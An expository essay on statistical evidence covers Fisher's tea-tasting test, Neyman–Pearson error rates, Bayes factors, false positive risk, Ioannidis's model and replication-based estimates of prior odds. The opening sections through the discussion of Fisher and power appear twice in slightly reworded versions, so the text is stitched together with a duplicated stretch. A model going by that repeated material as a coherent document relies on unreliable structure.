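# Prior beliefs and p-values: the Bayesian and frequentist accounts of statistical evidence

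## What do a p-value and a prior probability each tell you?

Statisticians have argued for about a century over how to draw conclusions from limited and noisy data, and much of the argument concerns p-values and prior probabilities. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives the hypothesis before taking the data into account. Frequentist statisticians rely on p-values and error rates, and don't assign probabilities to hypotheses. Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior and use the data to revise it. Most researchers learn the frequentist methods, but many of them interpret the results as the probability that a hypothesis is true, which is what a Bayesian analysis would give.

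### Ten pairs of cups

A person says they can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. To test this, an experimenter prepares ten pairs of cups, each with one milk-first cup and one tea-first cup, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which cup goes on the left. The taster picks out the milk-first cup in all ten pairs.

Someone who tastes no difference and guesses has a 1/2 chance of getting each pair right. Their chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)^10, which is 1/1024, or about 0.001. No score beats ten out of ten, so 1/1024 is also the p-value. The set-up is a variant of one by the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In his *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), the taster must sort eight cups, four of each kind, into two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them perfectly.

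For a score below ten, the p-value also includes the chance of getting a better score. There are ten ways to get exactly nine pairs right and one way to get all ten, so nine right has a p-value of 11/1024, or 0.011. Better scores are included because rarity alone means very little. Any particular sequence of right and wrong answers has a 1/1024 chance under guessing, including unremarkable sequences with five right and five wrong. Fisher imagined a case in which guessers rarely got a middling score but often got a perfect one. The middling score would then be no evidence of ability.

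The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under test, here that the taster is guessing. Usually the null is that there is no effect. Fisher required it to be exact, because the experimenter uses it to work out how often each result would occur if it were true. The guessing hypothesis is exact because it sets the hit rate at 1/2. A null that gives a parameter one exact value like this is called a point null. The alternative hypothesis is that the taster has some ability, meaning a hit rate above 1/2, but it doesn't specify how far above. Fisher thought that an experiment could disprove a null but never prove one.

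The calculation also depends on how the experimenter ran the test. In *The P-Value Chronicles*, Chamberlain, Ross and colleagues define the p-value on the condition that every assumption of the statistical model holds, as well as the null. Fisher gave the example of a test in which all the milk-first cups also had sugar in them. A taster who couldn't tell whether the milk went in first could still separate the two groups perfectly, and would then have an even chance of labelling them correctly. In the ten-pair test, the chance of a perfect score would be 1/2 instead of 1/1024. Random ordering protects against accidental differences between cups, but not against the experimenter sweetening only one kind.

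### Errors and power

Suppose the experimenter wants a yes-or-no answer and decides beforehand to reject the null if the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold called the significance level. Getting eight out of ten right gives a p-value of 56/1024, or about 0.055, so the experimenter rejects the null only if nine or ten are right.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A guesser may get nine right by luck, and the experimenter then rejects a true null. This is an error of the first kind, or a false alarm. Or a taster with real ability may get only seven right, and the experimenter fails to reject a false null, an error of the second kind. The significance level caps the rate of false alarms when the null is true. Here the actual rate is 11/1024, well under the cap, because scores come in whole numbers. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when a stated alternative is true,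 and it varies a great deal with the alternative:

| True hit rate per pair | Chance of ten right out of ten | Chance of nine or ten right (null rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A taster who is right 75% of the time would fail this test about three times out of four. Lowering the cutoff to eight right would raise the power for such a taster to 53%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 5.5%. Using more pairs can reduce both kinds of error. With twenty pairs and a cutoff of fifteen right, the power is 62% and the false-alarm rate is 2.1%.

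For larger samples, statisticians usually express a result as a z-score, which is its distance from the null value in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. A guesser would average fifty right in a hundred pairs, with a standard error of five, so sixty right is a z-score of 2. If deviations in both directions count against the null, a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

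### What Fisher, Neyman and Pearson thought a test was for

Fisher treated the p-value as a graded measure of how badly the data conflict with the null hypothesis, but he also used a threshold. In the tea essay he calls 5% a "usual and convenient" standard, which lets experimenters set aside results that fall short of it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace a shift in his advice from using a level such as 0.05 to mark results worth further attention to reporting the p-value itself. Fisher didn't think one significant result proved much. He pointed out that a one-in-a-million coincidence will happen about once in a million trials, however surprised we are that it happened to us. He thought experimenters had demonstrated a phenomenon when they knew how to run an experiment that would rarely fail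 to give a significant result.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the statistician Egon Pearson agreed with the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who doubted that a small probability could show whether a cluster of stars was a real system or a chance grouping. They thought that no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They instead offered "rules to govern our behaviour". An experimenter who follows a fixed rule can know that over many experiments they will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and that they will reject false ones often enough. Mathematics could show how to control these two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. Neyman and Pearson compared this decision to a court's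 choice of how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on the penalty and on the danger of letting the guilty go.

They also explained why a test needs an alternative. A guesser is equally likely to produce any of the 1024 possible sequences of answers, so every rule that rejects the null on eleven of them has the same false-alarm rate. One such rule rejects when the taster gets nine or more pairs right, and another rejects when the taster gets at most one right. A taster with a hit rate of 0.75 would trigger the first rule in 24% of tests, but the second in only about three tests in 100,000. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate and a single stated alternative, the most powerful rule rejects on the data whose probability under the alternative is highest relative to their probability under the null. In the tea test this ratio rises with the number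 of right answers for any hit rate above 1/2, so the nine-or-more rule is the most powerful against every such alternative. They noted that in cases like this even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test.

Fisher did not accept the second kind of error as part of significance testing. In the tea essay he says that it has no meaning there, because the only available expectations follow from the null. This seems too strong to me in practice if a designer has to choose the number of cups. Fisher himself recommended larger experiments because they were more "sensitive".

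## What do a p-value and a prior probability each tell you?

Statisticians have argued for about a century over how to draw conclusions from limited and noisy data, and much of the argument concerns p-values and prior probabilities. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives the hypothesis before taking the data into account. Frequentist statisticians rely on p-values and error rates, and do not assign probabilities to hypotheses. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior and use the data to revise it. Most researchers learn frequentist methods, but many of them read the results as the probability that a hypothesis is true, which is what a Bayesian analysis would give.

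### Ten pairs of cups

A person says they can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. An experimenter tests this with ten pairs of cups. Each pair has one milk-first cup and one tea-first cup, and the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left. The taster picks out the milk-first cup in all ten pairs.

Someone who tastes no difference and guesses has a 1/2 chance of getting each pair right. Their chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024 (about 0.001). Ten out of ten is the highest possible score, so 1/1024 is also the p-value. This test is a variant of one that the British statistician Ronald Fisher describes in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), where the taster must sort eight cups, four of each kind, into two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser has a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

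For a less-than-perfect score, the p-value also includes the chance of getting a better score. There are ten ways to get exactly nine pairs right and one way to get all ten, so nine right has a p-value of 11/1024, or 0.011. Better scores are included because rarity alone means very little. Under guessing, any particular sequence of right and wrong answers has a chance of 1/1024, even an unremarkable one with five right and five wrong. Fisher pointed out that if a middling score were rare but guessers often got a perfect one, the middling score would be no evidence of ability.

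The null hypothesis is the hypothesis under test, usually that there is no effect. Here it is that the taster is guessing. Fisher required the null to be exact because the experimenter uses it to calculate how often each result would occur. Guessing fixes the hit rate at 1/2, which makes it a point null, a null that gives a parameter one exact value. The alternative hypothesis is that the taster has some ability, meaning a hit rate above 1/2, but it doesn't specify how much. Fisher thought an experiment could disprove a null but never prove one.

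The calculation also depends on how the experimenter ran the test. In *The P-Value Chronicles*, Chamberlain, Ross and colleagues define the p-value on the condition that the null hypothesis and every assumption of the statistical model hold. Fisher gave the example of a test in which all the milk-first cups also had sugar in them. A taster who couldn't detect whether the milk was poured first could still separate the two groups perfectly by sweetness, and would then have an even chance of labelling them correctly. In the ten-pair test, the chance of a perfect score would be 1/2 instead of 1/1024. Random ordering protects against accidental differences between cups, but not against the experimenter sweetening only one kind.

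### Errors and power

Suppose the experimenter wants a yes-or-no answer and decides beforehand to reject the null if the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold called the significance level. Eight right out of ten has a p-value of 56/1024, or about 0.055, which is slightly too high, so the experimenter rejects the null only if nine or ten are right.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A guesser may get nine right by luck, and the experimenter then rejects a true null. This is an error of the first kind, or a false alarm. Or a taster with real ability may get only seven right, and the experimenter fails to reject a false null, an error of the second kind. The significance level caps the rate of false alarms when the null is true. Here the actual rate is 11/1024, well under the cap, because scores come in whole numbers. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when a stated alternative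 is true, and it varies a great deal with the alternative:

| True hit rate per pair | Chance of ten right out of ten | Chance of nine or ten right (null rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A taster who is right on three pairs out of four would fail this test about three times in four. Rejecting the null hypothesis at eight or more right would raise the power to detect such a taster to 53%, but also raise the false-alarm rate to 5.5%. Using more pairs can reduce both kinds of error. With twenty pairs and a cutoff of fifteen right, the power is 62% and the false-alarm rate is 2.1%.

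For larger samples, statisticians usually express a result as a z-score, which is its distance from the null value in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result. Someone guessing on a hundred pairs would get fifty right on average, with a standard error of five, so sixty right is a z-score of 2. If deviations in both directions count against the null, a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

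### What Fisher, Neyman and Pearson thought a test was for

Fisher treated the p-value as a graded measure of how badly the data conflict with the null, but he also used a threshold. In the tea essay he calls 5% a "usual and convenient" standard, which lets experimenters set aside results that fall short of it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* that he first offered a level such as 0.05 to mark results worth further attention, and later recommended reporting the p-value itself. He did not think one significant result settled much, since a one-in-a-million coincidence will still happen about one time in a million. In his view, experimenters have demonstrated a phenomenon when they know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

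In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the mathematician Jerzy Neyman and the statistician Egon Pearson (1933) proposed using tests as "rules to govern our behaviour". They thought that no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They shared the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand's doubt that a small probability could show whether a cluster of stars was a real system or a chance grouping. But an experimenter who follows a fixed rule can know that over many experiments they will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and that they will reject false ones often enough. Neyman and Pearson could show mathematically how to control the risks of these two errors, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. They compared this decision to choosing how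 many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on the penalty and on the danger of letting the guilty go.

They also explained why a test needs an alternative. A guesser is equally likely to produce any of the 1024 possible sequences of answers, so every rule that rejects on eleven of them has the same false-alarm rate. One such rule is to reject when the taster gets at most one pair right. A taster with a hit rate of 0.75 would trigger that rule in about 0.003% of tests, but would trigger the nine-or-more rule in 24%. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate and a single stated alternative, the most powerful rule rejects on the data whose probability under the alternative is highest relative to their probability under the null. In the tea test this ratio rises with the number of right answers for any hit rate above 1/2, so the nine-or-more rule is the most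 powerful against every such alternative. They noted that in cases like this even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test.

Fisher wrote that the second kind of error has no meaning in significance testing, because the only expectations available there are those that follow from the null hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with his advice on design. He recommended larger experiments because they can detect a weaker ability, which is close to what power measures.

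The Neyman–Pearson side was not uniform either. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, still described the aim as finding rules for adjusting our actions to observations. But the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson never held the plain accept-or-reject view that critics attack. The 1933 paper partly supports her, because it allows an investigator to "remain in doubt".

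Researchers commonly mix the two approaches. A researcher sets a significance level of 0.05, as Neyman and Pearson would, then reports a p-value of 0.001 as a measure of evidence, as Fisher would, and may then treat 0.001 as the risk that the conclusion is wrong. Lytsy and colleagues blame this mixture for much of the confusion about p-values. In the tea test, 1/1024 is the p-value for this taster's score. The rule's false-positive rate is 11/1024 whatever the taster scores, and neither number is the probability that this taster was guessing.

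### Two meanings of probability, and Bayes' theorem

Whether we can talk about that chance depends on what we mean by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) distinguishes physical probability, such as the long-run frequency of heads in a series of tosses, from epistemic probability, such as a person's degree of belief. If probability is a frequency, "the probability that this taster is guessing" makes no sense, because the taster either is guessing or isn't, so frequentists leave it out. As a degree of belief, it is an ordinary quantity that data can change.

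The change depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, treated as a function of the hypothesis. The middle column of the table above lists the likelihoods for a perfect score: 0.001 for guessing, 0.056 for a hit rate of 0.75, and 1 for a taster who never errs. These are not probabilities of the hypotheses, so they need not add up to 1. The hypothesis that the taster never errs has the highest likelihood in the table, but few people would conclude that it is true.

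Now take two hypotheses, G for guessing and A for a hit rate of 0.75. The probability that A is true and the data occur is P(A) × P(data | A), where the bar means "given". It is also P(data) × P(A | data). The same holds for G. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for G cancels P(data) and leaves Bayes' theorem in odds form:

P(A | data) / P(G | data) = [P(A) / P(G)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | G)]

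The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data. It equals the prior odds, the first term on the right, times the Bayes factor in favour of A, which is the probability of the data under A divided by their probability under G.

The encyclopedia works through a smaller case of five cups and five right answers. It gives ability a prior probability of 1/3 and guessing 2/3, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. The Bayes factor in favour of ability is (3/4)^5 divided by (1/2)^5, or about 7.6. This makes the posterior odds about 3.8 to 1 and the posterior probability of ability 243/307, or 79%. With the same prior and ten pairs out of ten, the Bayes factor is about 58 and the posterior probability of ability is about 97%. Someone with a different prior would get a different posterior.

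Unlike the p-value, the Bayes factor needs a specific alternative hypothesis. Ten right answers out of ten give a Bayes factor of 58 if the alternative is a taster with a hit rate of 0.75, and 1024 if it is an infallible taster. The Bayes factor also uses only the score that occurred. For nine right out of ten, the p-value includes the chance of a perfect score, which the taster did not get. The Bayes factor compares how probable exactly nine right answers are under each hypothesis, and with the 0.75 hit rate it comes to about 19 in favour of ability.

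### Reading the p-value backwards

The most common mistake about a p-value is to read it as the probability that the null is true. This confuses P(data | null) with P(null | data), which can differ widely. For example, the probability that a spade is black is 1, but the probability that a black card is a spade is 1/2. In the five-cup case, the p-value is 1/32, about 3%, while the posterior probability of guessing is 64/307, about 21%. In the ten-pair case, the figures are 0.1% and 3.4%.

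No adjustment to the p-value alone can turn it into the probability that the null is true, because the calculation assumes the null and doesn't include how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose that nobody can taste the difference. If enough people take the ten-pair test, about one in 1024 will get a perfect score, which has a p-value of 1/1024. The probability that a perfect scorer was guessing is then 1. If nearly everyone could reliably taste the difference, that probability would be close to 0, but the p-value would still be 1/1024.

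### How often researchers make the mistake

In November 2026 Uppsala University announced a systematic review of how people interpret statistical results, published in PLOS One by Lytsy and colleagues. They searched four databases up to August 2025 and included 55 studies from 1963 to 2024, with more than 15,000 participants in all. Most of the studies were questionnaires for students, researchers, clinicians or statisticians.

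Many surveys of how researchers interpret p-values descend from one that the psychologist Michael Oakes published in 1986. Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a test result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about it. One was that you have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and another was that you can deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis. Three of the statements were each accepted by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. In a German study from 2002 that used the same questions, 80% of methodology instructors, 90% of research psychologists and all of the psychology students got at least one wrong. Training in statistics helps less than one would hope. In *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel asked 75 doctoral students and 64 statisticians and epidemiologists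 whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Only 10.7% of the students and 12.5% of the professionals answered both questions correctly.

These figures don't give a rate for the inversion error alone, because many of them count anyone who makes any mistake, including the belief that a significant result proves the hypothesis or will almost certainly replicate. The reviewers thought the studies were too different to pool. Many of the studies had low or unknown response rates, and the reviewers suspect that people who answer such surveys know more statistics than people who don't, in which case the true error rates would be higher.

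Some of the questionnaires were faulty. A Saudi survey of 440 researchers and doctors marked as correct the answer that a p-value is the probability of rejecting a true null, which describes the significance level. Some respondents who say that a significant result shows the null to be improbable may also be right about a particular case, given a sensible prior they haven't stated, but they are wrong if they think the test alone shows this. Still, the error appears across countries, professions and six decades of surveys, and the reviewers saw no obvious decline after the debates over failed replications around 2015.

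Teaching may reduce misconceptions about p-values. Hefter (2026), in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, reports that they became less common after a short digital lesson built around a text that states and refutes them. Misconceptions can appear even in writing that warns against them. Gudmundsson (2026), in *Missförstånd om statistik vanliga även bland erfarna forskare*, a Swedish news article on the Uppsala review, quotes one of the reviewers warning against reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis, but also explains statistical significance, in brackets, as meaning that a result is real and not due to chance.

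## How likely is it that a significant result is a false alarm?

A significance level of 0.05 limits how often researchers reject a true null hypothesis. The share of their significant results that are false alarms depends on that level, but also on how many of the hypotheses they test are true and how often their tests detect a real effect.

### The screening calculation

Suppose researchers test for 1,000 possible effects, and 100 of them are real. With a power of 0.8, the tests detect 80 of the real effects. The null hypothesis is true for the other 900, and at a significance level of 0.05 the tests give 45 false alarms. That makes 125 significant results, of which 45, or 36%, are false alarms. This figure is higher than 5% because it is a share of the 125 significant results rather than of the 900 true nulls.

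In general, if π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true:

share of significant results that are false = level × (1 − π) / [level × (1 − π) + power × π]

The physician Stephen Pauker (2005) points out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a significant result is true are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of power to significance level. Here that ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, a 64% chance of being true. Doctors use the same calculation for screening tests, with disease prevalence in place of π.

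| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | False share of significant results, power 0.8 | False share, power 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 1% | 86% | 96% |

Every cell in the table uses the same significance level. Low power raises the share of significant results that are false alarms, because studies detect fewer real effects while the number of false alarms stays the same.

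### "p below 0.05" and "p equal to 0.05"

The 36% applies if we know only that a result was significant. If we also know that the p-value was 0.047, a false alarm is more likely, because real effects often produce p-values far below the threshold and only occasionally produce one just under it.

In the example with 100 true hypotheses, a standard z-test would give p-values below 0.001 for about 31 of the real effects, and p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 for only about 3. When the null is true, every p-value is equally likely, so the 900 true nulls give about 1 result below 0.001 and 9 between 0.04 and 0.05. Roughly three out of four results just under the threshold are therefore false alarms, compared with about one in thirty of those below 0.001. The 36% is the average over all significant results.

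In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun (2017) uses "false positive risk" to mean the probability that a result with a given p-value is a false alarm. He calculated it for an experiment that compares two groups of 16, where any real effect equals one standard deviation and the power is 0.78. If the prior probability of a real effect is 0.1, the false positive risk is 76% for a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, and 36% for all results at or below 0.05 taken together. If the prior is 0.5, the two figures are 26% and 6%. For a p-value of 0.001, the risk is still 8% with a prior of 0.1.

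Colquhoun also worked backwards from a chosen risk of a false alarm to the prior probability it requires. For that risk to be 5% after observing p = 0.05, an experimenter would have to be 87% sure before starting that the effect was real. He recommends publishing this required prior next to the p-value, so that readers can decide whether they find it believable.

Colquhoun considers the "p equals" figure correct for interpreting a single experiment, since the smaller p-values did not occur. That seems right for a reader who has the exact p-value. The "p below" figure suits questions such as how many false alarms a journal would print if it accepted everything under 0.05. The "p equals" figure depends more on the assumed size of the effect. In *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'* (2019), he accepts that false positive risk is a Bayesian quantity, that there are endless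 ways to calculate it, and that his own choice was arbitrary, though he thinks it reasonable. Other choices give other figures, but there is a limit to how strongly a p-value of 0.05 can count against a null under any of them.

### Ioannidis's argument that most findings are false

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the screening calculation to medical research and added a term for bias, u. This is the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as findings, for example because they redefined the outcome or tried extra subgroups until something was significant. He assumed that u is the same whether or not the effect is real.

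Even a modest u greatly increases the share of findings that are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, a u of 0.1 turns a tenth of the 20 missed effects into findings, which adds 2 true ones. It also turns a tenth of the 855 correct negatives into findings, which adds about 86 false ones. The false share rises from 36% to 61%.

Ioannidis chose inputs for nine kinds of study. The table below shows six of them, and the last column gives the result with u set to zero and the other inputs unchanged.

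| Kind of study | Prior odds of a real effect | Power | Bias (u) | Findings that are true | Findings that are true if u = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with adequate power | 1:1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 85% | 94% |
| Pooled analysis of good trials | 2:1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 85% | 97% |
| Pooled analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 1:3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 41% | 84% |
| Small early-phase trial, well run | 1:5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23% | 44% |
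| Exploratory epidemiology with adequate power | 1:10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20% | 62% |
| Search through thousands of candidates | 1:1,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Only two of the nine kinds of study get above 50% with the bias term, compared with four without it. The conclusion for the middle rows therefore depends heavily on how much bias one assumes. The assumed bias hardly matters for the last row, because true hypotheses are so rare there. Ioannidis gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia when about ten have one. With a power of 0.6 and a significance level of 0.05, the study would find 6 real links and about 5,000 false ones.

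The statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but denied that Ioannidis had proved that most published findings are false. They found his argument partly circular, since the only kinds of study in which a significant finding had at least a 50% chance of being true were those to which he had given a prior probability of at least 50%. They also objected that he treated all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05.

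Their other complaint was that the bias term stops any study from being convincing, and the arithmetic largely supports this. Even a study with perfect power and no chance errors would report a share u of its true nulls as findings, so no study can multiply the prior odds by more than 1/u. If u is 0.1 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, a significant result from this ideal study gives the hypothesis only a 53% chance of being true.

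In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis calls this ceiling a useful feature of the model. He answers that his examples range from 0.1% to 85%, that his equations work for any significance level, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Whether a fixed u is reasonable depends on the kind of bias. Trying extra subgroups can easily turn a p-value of 0.2 into 0.04 but will seldom turn it into 0.00001, so for this kind of bias the model underrates strong results. But a design flaw, such as the sugar in all the milk-first cups in Fisher's example, can produce a tiny p-value, and testing more cups will not help.

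Ioannidis also claimed that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives, but not a higher proportion of them. Both claims can hold, because the first fits a count of hypotheses with at least one significant result and the second fits a count of individual results. Suppose ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses. At least one team will get a significant result for practically all of the 100 true hypotheses and for about 361 of the 900 false ones, so a reader who hears only that some team found an effect will be misled 78% of the time. But the teams together produce 800 true and 450 false significant results, so the false share of individual results is still 36%.

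Critics also disliked dividing hypotheses into true ones, all with the same power, and false ones with an effect of exactly zero. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, reran Ioannidis's scenarios with effect sizes that vary continuously, and counted a hypothesis as true if its effect exceeded half a standard deviation. The results changed little. In the version with a single bell curve of effects, the probability that a significant result is true fell from 85% to 76% for a good randomised trial, and stayed below 50% in most scenarios. Neves and colleagues thus showed that the simplification did not cause the pessimistic result, but they kept Ioannidis's power, bias and prior odds and did not test whether those are realistic.

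### Measuring the share of true hypotheses

Most attempts to measure the prior instead of assuming it start from replications. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with only 36% of the replications.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set up betting markets on 44 of these replications before the results were known. Psychologists each received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated, meaning that the new result was significant in the same direction, and nothing otherwise. A contract's price can be read as the market's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate. Prices correctly predicted the outcomes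 of 29 of the 41 completed replications (71%), compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading. Later markets were similarly accurate, and *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* gives a pooled success rate of 73% over 104 replications.

A price gives the chance that a study will replicate, but Dreber and colleagues wanted the chance that its hypothesis was true before anyone tested it. For example, suppose a study has the average final price of 55 cents, and its replication has a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Let q be the probability that the hypothesis is true after the original result. Then 0.55 = 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q), so q is about 59%. If the original study had a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level, its significant result multiplied the odds that the hypothesis was true by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Dividing the odds after that result by 16 gives a prior probability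 of about 8%.

Dreber and colleagues used the details of each study to arrive at a median prior of 8.8%, with a range from 0.7% to 66%. The median rose to 56% after the original result. It then rose to 98% for the studies that replicated and fell to 6.3% for those that did not. They concluded that about 43% of the significant findings in these journals were false positives. They suggested that the priors were low because top psychology journals favor surprising results, so the figure may not hold for psychology in general.

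The second step is sensitive to power. If the replication's power is 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the original's is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same 55-cent price implies that q is 91% and the prior is 50%. Wilson and Wixted (2023) make a similar argument in *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology*. When power is low, a real effect tends to reach significance only in samples that exaggerate it, so a replication team that bases its sample size on the published effect will have too few participants to detect the real one reliably. In their model, half of the tested hypotheses are true and the original studies have a power of 0.5. Then 91% of the significant results are true, but only 58% replicate, because the replications have a power of 0.63 instead of the intended 0.92.

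That is still well above the observed 36%. Wilson and Wixted attribute the gap to questionable research practices, imperfect replications, or both. They say the true base rate is "not knowable" and that they picked 50% as a neutral value. Their model shows that a low replication rate does not prove that most findings are false, but the model is not evidence that half of psychologists' hypotheses are true.

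Other estimates are lower. Johnson, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, reanalysed the 100 replications, treating the results of unpublished studies as missing data. They estimated that about 7% of the tested hypotheses were true. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* proposes a range of 5% to 20%, which would require the original studies to have had power between 48% and 75%. A single replication rate is not enough to determine the share of true hypotheses, the power and the amount of bias all at once.

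Even with a large dataset, the estimated share of false alarms depends on how many tested hypotheses are assumed to be true. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, examined 487,996 test results from psychology papers and estimated that 17.7% of the significant ones were false, assuming that half of all tested hypotheses are true. If 10% were true and the error rates stayed the same, about 66% of the significant results would be false.

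The share also varies between fields, and *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* puts it lower in social psychology than in cognitive psychology. A larger project, SCORE, has since tried to replicate 274 effects from six fields, including economics, education and sociology. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that success rates were similar across fields. But a failed replication doesn't necessarily mean the original was a false alarm. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide. When the reanalysis combined each pair and corrected for bias in the original, it rejected the null for 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

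### Does a base rate apply to a single hypothesis?

All of these figures are frequencies in a pool of hypotheses, and philosophers disagree about what such a frequency implies for one member of the pool. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that frequentist tests commit the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a hypothesis by a test result while ignoring the base rate, the share of such hypotheses that are true. His example was a rare disease. In the version in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025), one person in 1,000 is ill, and the test is wrong 5% of the time for both the ill and the healthy. Out of 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the healthy. Someone drawn at random who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill. A significance test would still reject "healthy", because a positive result is improbable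 for a healthy person.

Deborah Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, recast the example as a college admission test, and later writers mostly discuss her version. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, the student is Isaac from Fewready Town, where one student in 1,000 is ready for college. Ready students almost always get high scores, but only 5% of unready students do. Isaac gets a high score, so by the same arithmetic as before, his chance of being ready is about 2%.

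Howson is right that a college that admitted every high scorer from Fewready Town, knowing nothing else about them, would be wrong about 98% of them. Mayo grants that using the base rate might make sense for someone placing repeated bets on students from the town. But the example does not show that frequentist testing is unsound. Frequentists developed their tests for cases where there is no such base rate, and Mayo accepts that they can use one when it exists. Dethier agrees with Mayo on this point and notes that Fisher also distinguished problems where the data allow the use of Bayes' theorem from problems that call for a significance test. Spanos (2010) also denies that frequentist tests are open to this criticism.

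Mayo goes further and argues that the base-rate reasoning itself is wrong. One of her objections is that it rates Isaac as probably unready whether his score is high or low, while it rates a student with the same score from a town where most are ready as probably ready. Declaring everyone in Fewready Town unready would rarely be wrong, but it would not test whether any particular student is ready.

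Separating the evidence from the conclusion partly answers this complaint. Isaac's high score multiplies the odds that he is ready by 20, whichever town he comes from. The low prior means only that he needs more evidence. After three high scores on independent tests, the odds that he is ready would be 8,000 to 999, a probability of about 89%. Mayo's objection holds against anyone who treats a high final probability as the only measure of what a score indicates. It also matters in practice if the college will only ever look at one test. Dethier adds that in the United States a home address is often a proxy for race, so using a town's base rate to judge an individual may carry the effects of discrimination into that judgement.

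Mayo's other objection is to the step from the town to Isaac. If one student in 1,000 is ready, a random draw has a 0.001 chance of picking a ready student, but it does not follow that Isaac, once picked, has a 0.001 probability of being ready. This is correct on the frequentist account, because Isaac either is ready or isn't. The philosopher Peter Achinstein replied that he meant probability as a reasonable degree of belief, and that belief should match the frequency when a random draw is all we know. That principle is an extra assumption, but it is hard to give up, because anyone who bet on randomly drawn students at very different odds would expect to lose money.

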